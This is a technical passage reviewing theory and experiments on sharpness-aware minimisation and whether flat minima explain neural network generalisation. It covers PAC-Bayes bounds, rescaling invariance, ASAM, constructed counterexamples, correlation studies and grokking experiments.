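For a large network, the square root is very large. With 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, and ten million weights, it exceeds 1 unless ‖w‖ is below about 7% of ρ. At ρ = 0.05, ‖w‖ would have to be below about 0.0035 for all ten million weights together. Since the loss cannot exceed 1, the bound is true but uninformative for any realistic network of this size.

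### Average and worst-case perturbations

A loose bound can still identify a useful quantity to minimise. But this bound gives no reason to prefer worst-case perturbations to random ones, because the worst-case loss only replaces the smaller average loss under random perturbations.

Replacing the average perturbation with the worst one makes the bound much looser. Near a minimum, the worst perturbation raises the loss Dλ_max/tr(H) times as much as the average one of the same length. This ratio is a million in a network with ten million weights and a trace ten times λ_max. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* gives a version of the bound that contains λ_max directly, but its sharpness term, Dσ²λ_max/2, is still the worst-case rise in loss, which equals the average rise only if all the eigenvalues are the same.

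Taken literally, the theory supports minimising the average loss under random noise. The support for using the worst direction instead comes from experiment. When Foret and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, SAM's perturbations gave higher test accuracy than random perturbations of fixed length.

The benefit of small groups in m-sharpness is equally hard to derive from the bound. The average of each group's worst-case loss is at least as large as the worst case of the average loss, because each group can have its own worst direction. Smaller groups therefore make the bound looser, although in practice they tend to improve test accuracy.

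### SAM as relaxed Bayesian inference

Bayesian methods also average over weights. They look for a distribution over weights that fits the data and stays close to a prior distribution. If that distribution is a Gaussian with mean m and a fixed standard deviation σ in every direction, and the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, the best m minimises E[L(m + ε)] plus a penalty on large weights, where ε is zero-mean Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. This is SAM's objective with an average in place of the maximum.

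Möllenhoff and Khan (2022), in *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes*, connect the two. They treat the average of the negative loss as a function of the Gaussian's parameters and replace it with its Fenchel biconjugate, the highest convex function that nowhere exceeds it. Part of the calculation is a search over all Gaussians for the one with the largest average of the loss minus a quadratic penalty. No average can exceed the largest value of the function, and a very narrow Gaussian centred on the highest point comes arbitrarily close to it. The search over Gaussians therefore reduces to a search for the worst single point, which gives

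max over ε of [ L(m + ε) − ‖ε‖²/(2σ²) ]

The relaxed objective softens SAM's maximum by replacing the fixed limit on distance with a penalty. Möllenhoff and Khan prove that for every ρ there is a σ, with a suitable weight penalty, for which the relaxed objective has the same minimisers as SAM's, assuming the worst perturbation has length exactly ρ at the solution. A larger σ smooths the objective more, which removes narrow minima but keeps wide ones.

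The theorem concerns SAM's stated objective, not the one-step update that people use. Like the PAC-Bayes argument, it gets the maximum by bounding an average, so neither explains why SAM should do better than a method that works with the average itself. Möllenhoff and Khan point out that Bayesian methods that learn both the mean and the variance still struggle in deep learning, and suggest that the cause may be poor algorithms rather than the simple Gaussian form.

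The connection was still useful in practice, because it led to a version of SAM that learns a separate variance for each weight. This version was sometimes more accurate than SAM, and its uncertainty estimates were comparable to those of the best Bayesian methods.

### Rescaling a network changes its sharpness

These arguments all involve adding noise or perturbations of a fixed size to the weights, so their conclusions depend on how large the weights are. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that a network can be made arbitrarily sharp without changing any of its predictions.

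Their main argument concerns networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by α and dividing those in the next layer by α therefore leaves the network's function unchanged.

A network with two weights, f(x) = w₂ · relu(w₁x), has one training example, x = 1 with target 1. When w₁ is positive, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero whenever w₁w₂ = 1. The table shows the effect of multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10.

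| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Prediction for x > 0 | Curvature along w₁ | Curvature along w₂ | λ_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (10, 0.1) | x | 0.01 | 100 | 100.01 |

In general, λ_max is α² + 1/α², which has no upper limit. The worst-case rise in loss within a fixed radius behaves similarly. Within 0.05 of (1, 1), the loss rises by at most about 0.0026. At the equivalent point (0.05, 20), moving the same distance can bring w₁ to zero, which makes the network output zero and raises the loss to 0.5.

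Dinh and colleagues prove that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, every minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent with arbitrarily large λ_max. A minimum that generalises better than another therefore always has an equivalent that generalises equally well but is sharper than the other minimum. In deeper networks, the same rescaling of the weights can enlarge many Hessian eigenvalues at once. Measuring flatness by the volume of the connected region where the loss stays nearly constant also fails, because in a ReLU network with one hidden layer this volume is infinite at every minimum where neither layer is entirely zero.

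The rescaling argument shows that sharp minima can generalise well, but not that very flat ones can generalise badly. In the two-weight example, no rescaling lowers λ_max below 2. Other ways of parameterising a network remove that limit. Weight normalisation, for example, stores a weight vector as a length s and a direction v/‖v‖. Lengthening v flattens the loss with respect to v without changing the function, so every minimum has equivalents that are arbitrarily flat or sharp in v.

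Defenders of flatness have replied that training does not produce such artificial cases. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) calls the counterexamples pathological and reports a strong correlation between sharpness and test error in practice. But *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* describes scale differences as frequent when comparing optimisers, which is a concern for comparisons of SAM with SGD. In the two-weight example, SAM could lower λ_max from 100 to 2 by moving along the valley from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1), without changing any predictions. Some of the drop in λ_max that researchers have measured under SAM may come from this kind of rescaling.

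### Scale-adjusted neighbourhoods

One remedy is to measure each perturbation relative to the weight it changes. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, replace SAM's ball of radius ρ with an ellipsoid. In its simplest form, the allowed perturbations satisfy

Σ (εᵢ/wᵢ)² ≤ ρ²

Adaptive sharpness measures how much the loss can rise when each weight changes by up to a fraction ρ of its size. Suppose the loss depends only on the product w₁w₂. At (1, 1), each weight can change by up to ρ, while at (10, 0.1) the first can change by up to 10ρ and the second by up to 0.1ρ. If the weights change by fractions a and b, the product becomes (1 + a)(1 + b) at both points, so the worst-case loss is the same. Kwon and colleagues prove that adaptive sharpness stays constant under any rescaling of the weights that leaves the loss unchanged, provided the neighbourhood scales with the weights. They also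 report that it correlates more strongly than ordinary sharpness with the gap between training and test loss.

To turn the measure into an algorithm, let T be the diagonal matrix with entries |wᵢ|. The uphill step of adaptive SAM (ASAM) is

ε = ρT²∇L(w)/‖T∇L(w)‖

and the rest of the update is the same as in SAM. On the loss |w₁ · relu(w₂) − 0.04|, SAM heads for the balanced point (0.2, 0.2), while ASAM settles close to where it first reaches the valley. From one starting point, SAM with ρ = 0.05 never reached the valley at all.

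Correcting for differences of scale improved SAM's accuracy only slightly in most of the networks that Kwon and colleagues tested, which suggests that these differences are not a serious flaw in SAM. The table gives the networks' test accuracy in per cent. SGD ran for twice as many epochs.

| Data set and network | SGD | SAM | ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 81.56 | 83.42 | 83.68 |
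| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 73.12 | 75.16 | 75.86 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 68.70 | 69.84 | 70.60 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.79 | 76.39 | 76.63 |

ASAM has its own PAC-Bayes bound, in which the sharpness term no longer changes under rescaling. The other term still grows with ‖w‖², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), so the bound can still give very different guarantees for weights that compute the same function.

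Other changes to the weights besides rescaling also leave predictions unchanged. A classifier usually ends in a softmax, which turns one score per class into probabilities and depends only on the differences between the scores. Adding the same vector to every class's weights in the last layer shifts all the scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same. This shift doesn't change the size or shape of SAM's ball of allowed perturbations, but it does change ASAM's ellipsoid. For example, if two classes have weights 1 and −1 for some input, adding 100 to both leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged but makes the perturbations ASAM allows to those weights about 100 times as large.

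In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) analyses the same problem in relative flatness, another measure that corrects for scale. The shift does not change the exact measure, but it can make the simpler upper bound that researchers use in its place arbitrarily large. Even the standard convention of fixing one class's weights at zero doubles the bound on average, compared with weights centred on their mean. Subtracting the mean fixes this defect, but a measure corrected for one symmetry can remain, or become, sensitive to another.

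### Small networks in which the flattest minima fail

The rescaling argument does not rule out a weaker claim, that the flattest minima always generalise. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) tested this claim in two-layer ReLU networks. They had already proved that full-batch SAM reduces λ_max and single-example SAM reduces the trace, so they trained with single-example SAM and measured sharpness by the trace.

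Each input is a list of d numbers, each randomly 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. The experiments use d = 30 and 100 training examples, so a network can either learn the rule or memorise the examples. The theorems concern networks that fit every training example exactly under squared error.

Wen and colleagues compared four versions of the network, which differed in their use of biases and normalisation. A bias is a constant added to a hidden unit's input, which lets the unit switch on at a threshold other than zero. The normalised versions use simplified forms of batch normalisation, which divides each hidden unit's output by its typical size over the training set, and layer normalisation, which divides all the hidden outputs for one input by their combined length.

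| Network | Do all the flattest minima generalise? (proved) | Result of single-example SAM (observed) |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes, with somewhat more than d examples | Generalises perfectly |
| Batch normalisation | Yes, under a strong condition on the training set | Generalises well |
| Biases | No | Fails to generalise |
| Biases and layer normalisation | No | Generalises almost perfectly |

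In the first two networks, flatness explains the success. Without biases, a small trace forces the weights to be small in a suitable sense, which limits how complicated a function the network can compute. The test loss of the flattest minima is then at most of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. Kernel methods based on the linearised network need on the order of d² examples for the same problem.

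With batch normalisation, the theorem requires the training set to contain all four combinations of the first two inputs for each setting of the others, and those settings to be varied enough. Networks that are nearly as flat as possible then compute the correct rule and almost ignore the irrelevant inputs. Single-example SAM found such a solution even without this condition. The first-layer weights for the two relevant inputs had norms of about 42.5 each, and the largest norm for any other input was 5.65.

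Adding biases changes the answer. Wen and colleagues construct a network with one hidden unit per training example, and set each unit's threshold so high, using the bias, that it responds only to its own example. The network is correct on all 100 training examples and outputs zero for every other input. Its error rate is 1 − n/2ᵈ, which is almost exactly 100% here.

This memorising network is nevertheless as flat as possible. For a network that fits the data exactly, the trace is twice the average of ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖², the squared gradient of the output on each training example. Wen and colleagues show that each of these squared gradients is at least 2√(d + 1), whatever the weights. With d = 30, the minimum trace for a network that fits the data is therefore about 22.3, and the memorising network attains it. A network with four active units, one for each combination of the first two inputs, computes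 the rule perfectly and has the same trace.

In the network with biases, single-example SAM reached a much flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), as the usual explanation requires, but it generalised much worse. Its test performance began to deteriorate after 4,000 epochs. The same happened with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU.

The baseline penalised large weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharpness. Weight size distinguishes the two equally flat networks. With 30 inputs and 100 examples, the memorising network needs very high thresholds, and its weight vector has a length of at least 337, compared with about 8 for the four-unit network. The failure is therefore compatible with the PAC-Bayes bound, which contains ‖w‖ as well as sharpness, but the sharpness term alone cannot explain generalisation.

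The result for the network with layer normalisation is the most surprising. This network also has both memorising and generalising minima with the smallest possible trace, so minimising sharpness alone would not favour either kind. Yet SAM found a minimum that generalises, even when Wen and colleagues capped the size of the first-layer weights and biases, which prevented SAM from lowering sharpness merely by making them larger.

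Something other than the final trace must have determined which solution was reached. It could be the starting weights, the path SAM takes through weight space, or a bias towards some kinds of hidden features. Ordinary gradient descent may share this factor. The result shows that low sharpness, as measured by the trace, does not fully explain why SAM generalises in this network.

### Convex losses

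A network's many minima and symmetries complicate these examples. In *Flat Minima and Generalization*, Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026; first released in 2025) show that flat minima can generalise poorly even when the loss is convex. They assume that the loss on each data point is non-negative and has curvature at most β. Earlier work had shown that, in this setting, GD and SGD generalise optimally when some weights fit all the data, with a test loss of order 1/n.

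Under a very strict definition of flatness, a minimum has flatness radius R if the loss is exactly zero everywhere within a distance R of it. A counterexample under this definition is also a counterexample under most looser ones.

The first result shows that flat minima can generalise badly. Each example is a random list of 2ⁿ zeros and ones, where n is the number of training examples, and each entry determines whether the corresponding weight matters for that example. Any given weight has only a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of being irrelevant to the whole training set, but with 2ⁿ weights there is a good chance that at least one is. Setting that weight to 1 leaves the training loss at zero, both at this point and within a distance R of this point. On new data the weight matters half the time, so for R up to ½ the average loss is at least 1/16, however large n is.

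The same training loss has a sharp minimum with zero test loss. It lies at the edge of the flat region around the ideal weights, where a step outwards raises the loss as fast as the limit on curvature allows. The centre of that region is flat and also generalises well, so the example shows that flatness is not sufficient for generalisation, but it does not show that flatness is harmful. It is still an open question whether there are problems in which all flat minima generalise badly.

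An algorithm might still avoid the bad minima, so Schliserman and colleagues study two full-batch algorithms. Exact sharpness-aware descent takes its gradient at the point of highest loss within distance ρ of the current weights, while SAM takes its gradient after the usual normalised uphill step. The table summarises what they prove about the average of the weights over T steps, omitting constants.

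| Quantity | Exact sharpness-aware descent | Normalised SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | At most 1/(ηT) + β·max(ρ − R, 0)² | The same |
| Worst training loss within ρ | The same bound, so the minimum is flat if ρ is close to R | Can stay at order ρ² even if a flat minimum exists |
| Test loss in the worst constructed case | At least η²(ρ − R)²T, for ρ sufficiently above R | At least η²ρ²T, for R = 0 |

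Exact descent therefore finds flat minima, but these can generalise poorly. In the construction, each step moves the weights about η(ρ − R) in a new direction that is irrelevant to the training data but harmful on new data. After T steps, the squared displacement is about η²(ρ − R)²T. A radius ρ only about 1/√T larger than R is therefore enough to keep the test loss from shrinking with more training data.

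SAM does not always reach a flat minimum, as an example with one weight shows. Let the loss be zero for |w| ≤ 0.5 and ½(|w| − 0.5)² beyond that, with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2. If SAM approaches from the right, its last step carries the weight at most 0.02 past the edge, to 0.48 or above. The gradient there is zero, so there is no uphill direction and the weight stops, although the loss begins to rise at most 0.02 away. The earlier theorems about drift do not apply because they assume that a minimum has curvature in the directions leading away from the set of minima.

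Normalisation causes the damage to SAM's test loss. The constructed loss has a tiny gradient at the starting point, so GD would hardly move. SAM rescales that gradient to an uphill step of length ρ, and its update then moves the weights by about ηρ in a harmful direction. This movement creates a tiny gradient in the next direction, and the process repeats. Even with moderate settings of η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, η²ρ²T reaches 0.25 after 10,000 steps, although the theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified.

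Schliserman and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the expected test loss, the same for both algorithms. They do this by bounding how much the final weights change when one training example changes. For η ≤ 1/(4β), the test loss is at most of order

‖w₁ − w\*‖²/(ηT) + ηβ²ρ²T + β²ηT/n² + (β + β³η²T²/n²)·max(ρ − R, 0)²

where w₁ is the starting point and w\* is a flat minimum. The second term is the extra cost compared with GD, and it is close to the lower bounds, though not equal to them. If T = n, η is of order 1/β and ρ is not much larger than R, the bound becomes β/n + βρ²n. This matches the guarantee for GD only if ρ is at most about 1/n, or 0.00002 with 50,000 examples. At practical radii, the theory therefore guarantees much less for SAM than for GD.

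### From constructed examples to ordinary networks

The convex examples are weak evidence of how often SAM fails in practice. The number of weights they require grows exponentially with the size of the training set, reaching about a million for 20 examples and a number with more than 15,000 digits for 50,000. Their loss functions are also designed only to make the algorithm fail. Schliserman and colleagues stress that their results do not imply that sharpness-aware methods are worse than GD in general, and they list the exponential dimension among the open problems.

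The failure that Wen and colleagues observed is harder to dismiss because it arose in ordinary training on a simple data set. Their theorem about memorising minima also holds for deeper networks with biases. But the data set had only 100 examples with 30 inputs each, which is far from image classification, and practical SAM uses mini-batches and usually weight decay. The networks in which SAM's gains are best documented also have normalisation layers and convolutions, and the small experiments show that such details can reverse the result.

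A guarantee based on flatness may also require flatter minima than training reaches. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) studies networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. For these networks, a bound that covers every minimum with a trace below some limit becomes vacuous if the limit is too high. The threshold depends on the size of the problem, so knowing that SAM has halved λ_max, or even the trace, is not enough to show that the remaining minima all generalise.

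All these examples are compatible with a much weaker version of the second premise. For a given architecture, with weights of ordinary size, the flatter minima among those that training reaches may tend to generalise better. No theorem here proves or refutes this for large networks. Even if it is true, some other property of those minima could be responsible for both the flatness and the accuracy.

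## Experiments that separate flatness from generalisation

The simplest test of the link between flatness and generalisation is to train many networks, measure the sharpness of each and see whether the flatter ones make fewer mistakes on new data. A correlation can mislead, because something else, such as the learning rate, may affect both sharpness and test error. A stronger test is to make networks flatter or sharper on purpose and see whether test error changes too, but most ways of changing flatness also change other things.

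### Correlations across trained models

Early comparisons often found lower test error in flatter networks, but they used small data sets such as CIFAR-10 and mostly convolutional networks. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to transformers and larger data sets. It considered a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and test error correlate closely across models, and a weak one, that the flattest models generalise well even if some sharper ones do too.

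The experiments used adaptive sharpness, a scale-adjusted measure that Kwon and colleagues introduced. In the main image experiments, each weight could change by up to 0.2% of its size, and sharpness was the largest resulting rise in loss for each group of 256 training examples, averaged across groups.

Adaptive sharpness still depends on a network's confidence. If a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying its logits (the class scores passed to the softmax) by a large constant drives both the cross-entropy loss and the sharpness towards zero without changing any prediction. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measured sharpness after dividing the logits by their standard deviation.

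The table shows the rank correlation between sharpness and test error. It is 1 if the sharper of any two models always has the higher test error, and −1 if the sharper one always has the lower. If flatness helps, the correlation should be positive.

| Models | What differed between them | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Data augmentation, weight decay, dropout | Near zero or negative |
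| 72 versions of CLIP, an image model, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, training length, augmentation and other settings | Weak on ImageNet, negative on unfamiliar kinds of image |
| 50 copies of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
| 200 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, augmentation, SAM's radius | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the measure |
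| 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | The same | −0.68 without normalised logits |

Andriushchenko and colleagues found no consistent support for even the weak hypothesis. A lack of variation in test error does not explain this, since it ranged from 21.8% to 37.2% among the ImageNet transformers and from 45% to 95% among the BERT models on one set of unusual sentence pairs. Being far from a minimum does not explain the CIFAR-10 result either, because they kept only networks with at most 1% training error.

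Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness and test error correlated strongly among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation. The correlation broke down when they compared networks trained with different augmentation, because augmentation changed test error in a way that sharpness did not reflect. A smaller study that used only one augmentation setting could therefore have concluded that sharpness predicts test error.

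The learning rate explains some of the changes in the sign of the correlation between flatness and generalisation. Networks trained with larger learning rates tended to be flatter. Large learning rates often help when a ResNet is trained from random weights, so flatter ResNets tend to have lower test error. When fine-tuning CLIP, large learning rates damage pretrained features that help the model with unfamiliar images, so flatter models do worse on those images.

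Even in a simple model, the right measure of sharpness depends on the data. In a diagonal linear network, the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each coefficient βᵢ is the product of two weights, uᵢvᵢ. For uncorrelated inputs and suitably scaled perturbations, average-case sharpness at a minimum is proportional to the sum of the |βᵢ|, and worst-case sharpness to the largest |βᵢ|. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) have a smaller sum than (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) (1 against 2) but a larger maximum (1 against 0.5). A small sum is a good sign for generalisation if only a few inputs matter, but a small maximum is a better sign if many matter about equally.

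Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such networks on a task in which 90% of the true coefficients were zero. The average-case measure correlated with test loss at about 0.8, while the worst-case measure could rank the networks in the opposite order. For large networks trained on real images, nobody knows in advance which measure to choose. *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay* (2026) still summarises the evidence as showing that final sharpness does not consistently predict generalisation in practice.

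### Regularised networks that are sharper and more accurate

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained ResNets, VGG networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They varied only whether the training recipe included weight decay, data augmentation or SAM, changing one at a time. They used ten random seeds for each setting. For a given seed, every network had the same initial weights and was trained on the data in the same order.

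Two of the three measures of sharpness do not change when one rescales the layers. The first, relative flatness, multiplies the curvature of the loss in the last layer by the size of that layer's weights. Despite the name, a low value means a flat minimum. The second, the Fisher–Rao norm, combines the weights with the gradients of the loss. The third measure is the average change in loss at 100 nearby points.

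The regularised networks were often sharper than the plain ones, yet made fewer mistakes on new images. They were also often better calibrated (their confidence matched their accuracy more closely), more accurate on corrupted images and more consistent from one run to the next. However, among 240 networks of each of two architectures trained on CIFAR-10, flatter networks tended to have a smaller gap between training and test performance when trained without regularisation, but not when trained with both augmentation and SAM.

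Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the function that a network learns. In a small experiment, they trained networks to separate points on two concentric circles and then moved the circles closer together. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. Wrong training labels also raised sharpness, but they lowered test accuracy. A sharp minimum can therefore result from memorised errors or from a correct boundary that passes through a narrow gap.

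SAM often raised sharpness in these experiments, although it lowered λ_max in the earlier comparisons. The sharpness measures differ, and the networks' confidence may explain part of the discrepancy. Under cross-entropy, the relative flatness measure, on which lower values mean flatter, falls as a network becomes more certain about its training examples. Regularisation usually limits this certainty, so a regularised network can score as sharper without having a more complex decision boundary. Matching the seeds does not control for this, because the networks still finish with different training losses.

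### Flat networks that still memorise

In grokking, a network memorises its training data long before it generalises. Its accuracy on other examples stays low, often for thousands of epochs, and then rises abruptly. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) used grokking to test whether SAM's preference for flat minima is enough to cause generalisation.

The task was to add two numbers modulo 97 or 113. Harwani trained transformers with one or two layers on 30% of the possible pairs and tested them on the rest. The optimiser was AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, and every gradient used the full training set. There were four conditions:

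- no regularisation
- weight decay
- SAM without weight decay
- SAM with weight decay

Each condition had five random seeds, and the SAM conditions also had nine values of the radius ρ. A run counted as generalising once both training and validation accuracy passed 99%.

None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalised. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 198 did. The table shows results for the one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97. For SAM alone, it uses the ρ that gave the lowest λ_max, and for SAM with weight decay, the ρ that gave the fastest generalisation.

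| Training | Runs that generalised | Mean validation accuracy | Mean final λ_max | Mean epochs to generalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0 of 5 | 26% | 0.0017 | – |
| SAM alone, ρ = 1.25 | 0 of 5 | 34% | 0.00001 | – |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 99.9% | 0.16 | 11,169 |
| SAM with ρ = 1 and weight decay | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.73 | 2,798 |

A low λ_max is therefore not enough to make a network generalise. In this setting, even the unregularised networks that memorised were much flatter than those that generalised. Harwani also concludes that flatness is not necessary for generalisation.

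That second conclusion is less certain because the networks may have differed in confidence. Without weight decay, a network's logits can keep growing after it has fitted its training data, which drives both the loss and its curvature towards zero. Some of the difference in λ_max may therefore reflect confidence, and a measure that corrected for it might rank the networks differently.

The experiment also used full-batch SAM, which in theory penalises λ_max but seems to improve accuracy on images very little. Its failure here does not rule out a benefit from small-batch SAM, which also penalises other quantities.

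With weight decay present, networks generalised in fewer epochs with SAM than without it. Harwani divided the number of epochs each run needed with weight decay alone by the number needed with both weight decay and SAM, using the same seed. For one-layer networks, the median ratio reached 3.99 on addition modulo 97 and 3.38 modulo 113. For two-layer networks, the best medians were 1.59 and 2.01. A SAM epoch takes about twice as much computation, so the fourfold gain in epochs is about twofold in computation, and the two-layer gains largely disappear.

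The speed-up generally grew with ρ up to a point and then shrank. Harwani found a similar pattern in image and text classification, but did not test whether SAM alone could cause generalisation in those tasks.

Flatness at the end of training does not explain why SAM speeds up generalisation. In the table, the runs with SAM and weight decay generalised about four times sooner than those with weight decay alone, but they finished with a higher λ_max. If lower curvature speeds up generalisation, it must do so earlier in training.

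### Equal trace but different norms

Harwani explains the role of weight decay with two small ReLU networks, similar to the equally flat networks that Wen and colleagues built for the same task. Each example again has d inputs of 1 or −1, and its label is the product of the first two. A positive number r sets the scale of the weights.

As in their construction, the memorising network has one hidden unit for each training example xᵢ. The unit's input weights are rxᵢ, its bias is −r(d − 1) and its output weight is yᵢ/r, where yᵢ is the label. On xᵢ, the unit receives rd − r(d − 1) = r and contributes yᵢ to the output. Any other input differs from xᵢ in at least one place, which lowers the total by at least 2r and switches the unit off. The network therefore outputs yᵢ on each training example xᵢ and zero on every new input.

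The generalising network can again have just four hidden units. Each unit responds to one combination (z₁, z₂) of the first two inputs and has input weights rz₁ and rz₂, bias −r and output weight z₁z₂/r. Exactly one unit is active for any input, again with value r, so the output is always the correct product.

The loss here is half the mean squared error, so the trace equals the squared length of the output's gradient, averaged over the training examples. Both networks have one active unit per example, with the same activation and the same size of output weight. The squared gradient is r² for the output weight, d/r² for the input weights and 1/r² for the bias, so the trace is r² + (d + 1)/r² for both networks. Their norms differ because the memorising network needs many more units, each with a much larger bias. The table uses 30 inputs, 100 training examples and r = 1.

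| Property | Memorising network | Generalising network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 100 | 4 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 32 | 32 |
| Squared length of the weight vector | 87,200 | 16 |
| λ_max | 0.32 | At least 1 |

Weight decay therefore strongly favours the generalising network, while the trace favours neither. Harwani proves that with enough training examples the generalising network always has the smaller norm.

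Harwani explains SAM's speed-up through stability, using the formula in which SAM raises the effective curvature. As weight decay reduces r, the memorising network's output weights have to grow to keep fitting the labels, and its curvature eventually rises too. Over some range of r, that curvature is too high for SAM but not for gradient descent, so SAM leaves the memorising solution while gradient descent stays there.

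The last row of the table weakens this explanation. In the generalising network, many examples share a hidden unit, so their gradients overlap and concentrate the curvature in fewer directions. At the same scale, its λ_max is more than three times that of the memorising network, so SAM would become unstable at the generalising solution first. The argument can explain why SAM leaves a memorising solution, but not why it then settles at a generalising one, unless the two have different scales. Also, the theorem applies to squared error, whereas the transformers used cross-entropy.

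The weight norm may not predict generalisation for every optimiser either. Harwani limits the claim to AdamW and SAM because a different optimiser has found solutions to similar tasks that generalise with much larger weights.

### Making networks sharper on purpose

In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) argue that networks cannot generalise well without flatness. This is compatible with Harwani's finding that flatness is not enough, since a necessary condition need not be sufficient.

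Han and colleagues first tracked relative flatness during grokking on modular arithmetic. Sharpness by this measure stayed high while the network memorised and fell steeply at about the time it began to generalise. Because the timing could be a coincidence, they also subtracted a multiple of the measure from the training loss, which rewards sharpness.

With this reward throughout training, a ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10 reached about 60% validation accuracy, compared with 78% at best. A vision transformer on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, reached 38% instead of 43%. In other runs, Han and colleagues removed the reward partway through and applied standard regularisation. Accuracy then recovered, while the measure fell from about 2,210 to 1.9 on CIFAR-10 and from about 22,213 to 313 on ImageNet-100. Two small language models fine-tuned to classify sentiment showed the same pattern.

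Neural collapse is the tendency of a network's internal representations of each class to shrink to a single point. In a comparison experiment, discouraging neural collapse in a similar way did not lower accuracy, so interfering with training does not always cause harm.

But the reward changes more than flatness. To keep the computation manageable, Han and colleagues used an upper bound on relative flatness, which for one example is

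‖W‖² ‖φ‖² (1 − Σpₖ²)

W holds the last layer's weights, φ is that layer's input and pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. The last factor is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Larger weights or less certain predictions can therefore increase the reward, and either could reduce accuracy. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the reward conflicts with cross-entropy, which favours certainty. An accuracy of 60% on ten classes is also far above chance, so the result concerns how well a network generalises, not whether it does.

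Opazo tested this intervention on 45 pairs of networks with identical predictions. In each pair, a shift of the last-layer weights had made one network's bound 100 times larger without changing its predictions. After one training step with the reward, the two networks in every pair made different predictions. The intervention's effect therefore depends partly on how the weights represent a function.

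In longer CIFAR-10 runs, the reward did lower accuracy, by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Accuracy recovered after Opazo removed the reward and changed the optimiser settings. With a corrected bound, however, only one of five runs in one version and two of five in another met Opazo's full criterion for delayed generalisation. Opazo concludes that it is still unresolved whether exact relative flatness is necessary.

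Han and colleagues also note that rewarding sharpness reliably hurts generalisation, but encouraging flatness helps little. They suggest that SGD already reaches minima that are flat enough. If so, flatness could be necessary for good generalisation and still not explain why SAM does better than SGD.

### Forgetting biases instead of reducing sharpness

In *Forget Sharpness*, Vani, Tung and colleagues (2024) propose another source for SAM's advantage. In their account, the uphill step makes the model temporarily forget some of its undesirable biases, so the gradient at the ascent point depends less on them. They relate this to the information bottleneck principle, under which a good representation keeps only the information needed to predict the label. They also use forgetting to explain why small groups of examples work better in the uphill step.

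Vani and colleagues report that forgetting can correlate with generalisation more strongly than flatness does. This is only a correlation, but they also designed a new perturbation that targets biases in the model's outputs, whereas SAM's uphill step targets those that the steepest direction exposes. In their experiments, their perturbation outperformed SAM and two of its variants, ASAM and GSAM, on ImageNet and when they transferred the networks to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even though it sometimes converged to sharper regions than those methods.

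An improvement on SAM therefore does not have to come from greater flatness. The result does not establish that ordinary SAM works through forgetting, since the new perturbation might help for a different reason than SAM's does.

### Lower sharpness through overconfidence

SAM's gains are best documented on images. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict the next token in a large collection of web text. SAM did worse than AdamW despite using twice as much computation per step. Its results got worse as ρ increased, and the best value of ρ appeared to be zero.

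To find out why, they split the Hessian into two parts:

H = (1/n) Σᵢ JᵢᵀPᵢJᵢ + (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ gᵢₖ∇²fₖ(xᵢ)

fₖ is the logit for class k, and Jᵢ contains the derivatives of all the logits for example i with respect to the weights. Pᵢ and gᵢₖ are the second and first derivatives of that example's loss with respect to the logits. The term ρHu that SAM adds to the gradient therefore has two parts as well, which give SAM two ways of reducing sharpness.

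SAM can reduce the first part by changing only the logits. With two classes and a predicted probability p for one of them, every entry of Pᵢ has size p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, whether or not the prediction is correct. A network can therefore become flatter just by becoming overconfident. It can reduce the second part only by predicting the targets better or by making its logits depend more simply on the weights.

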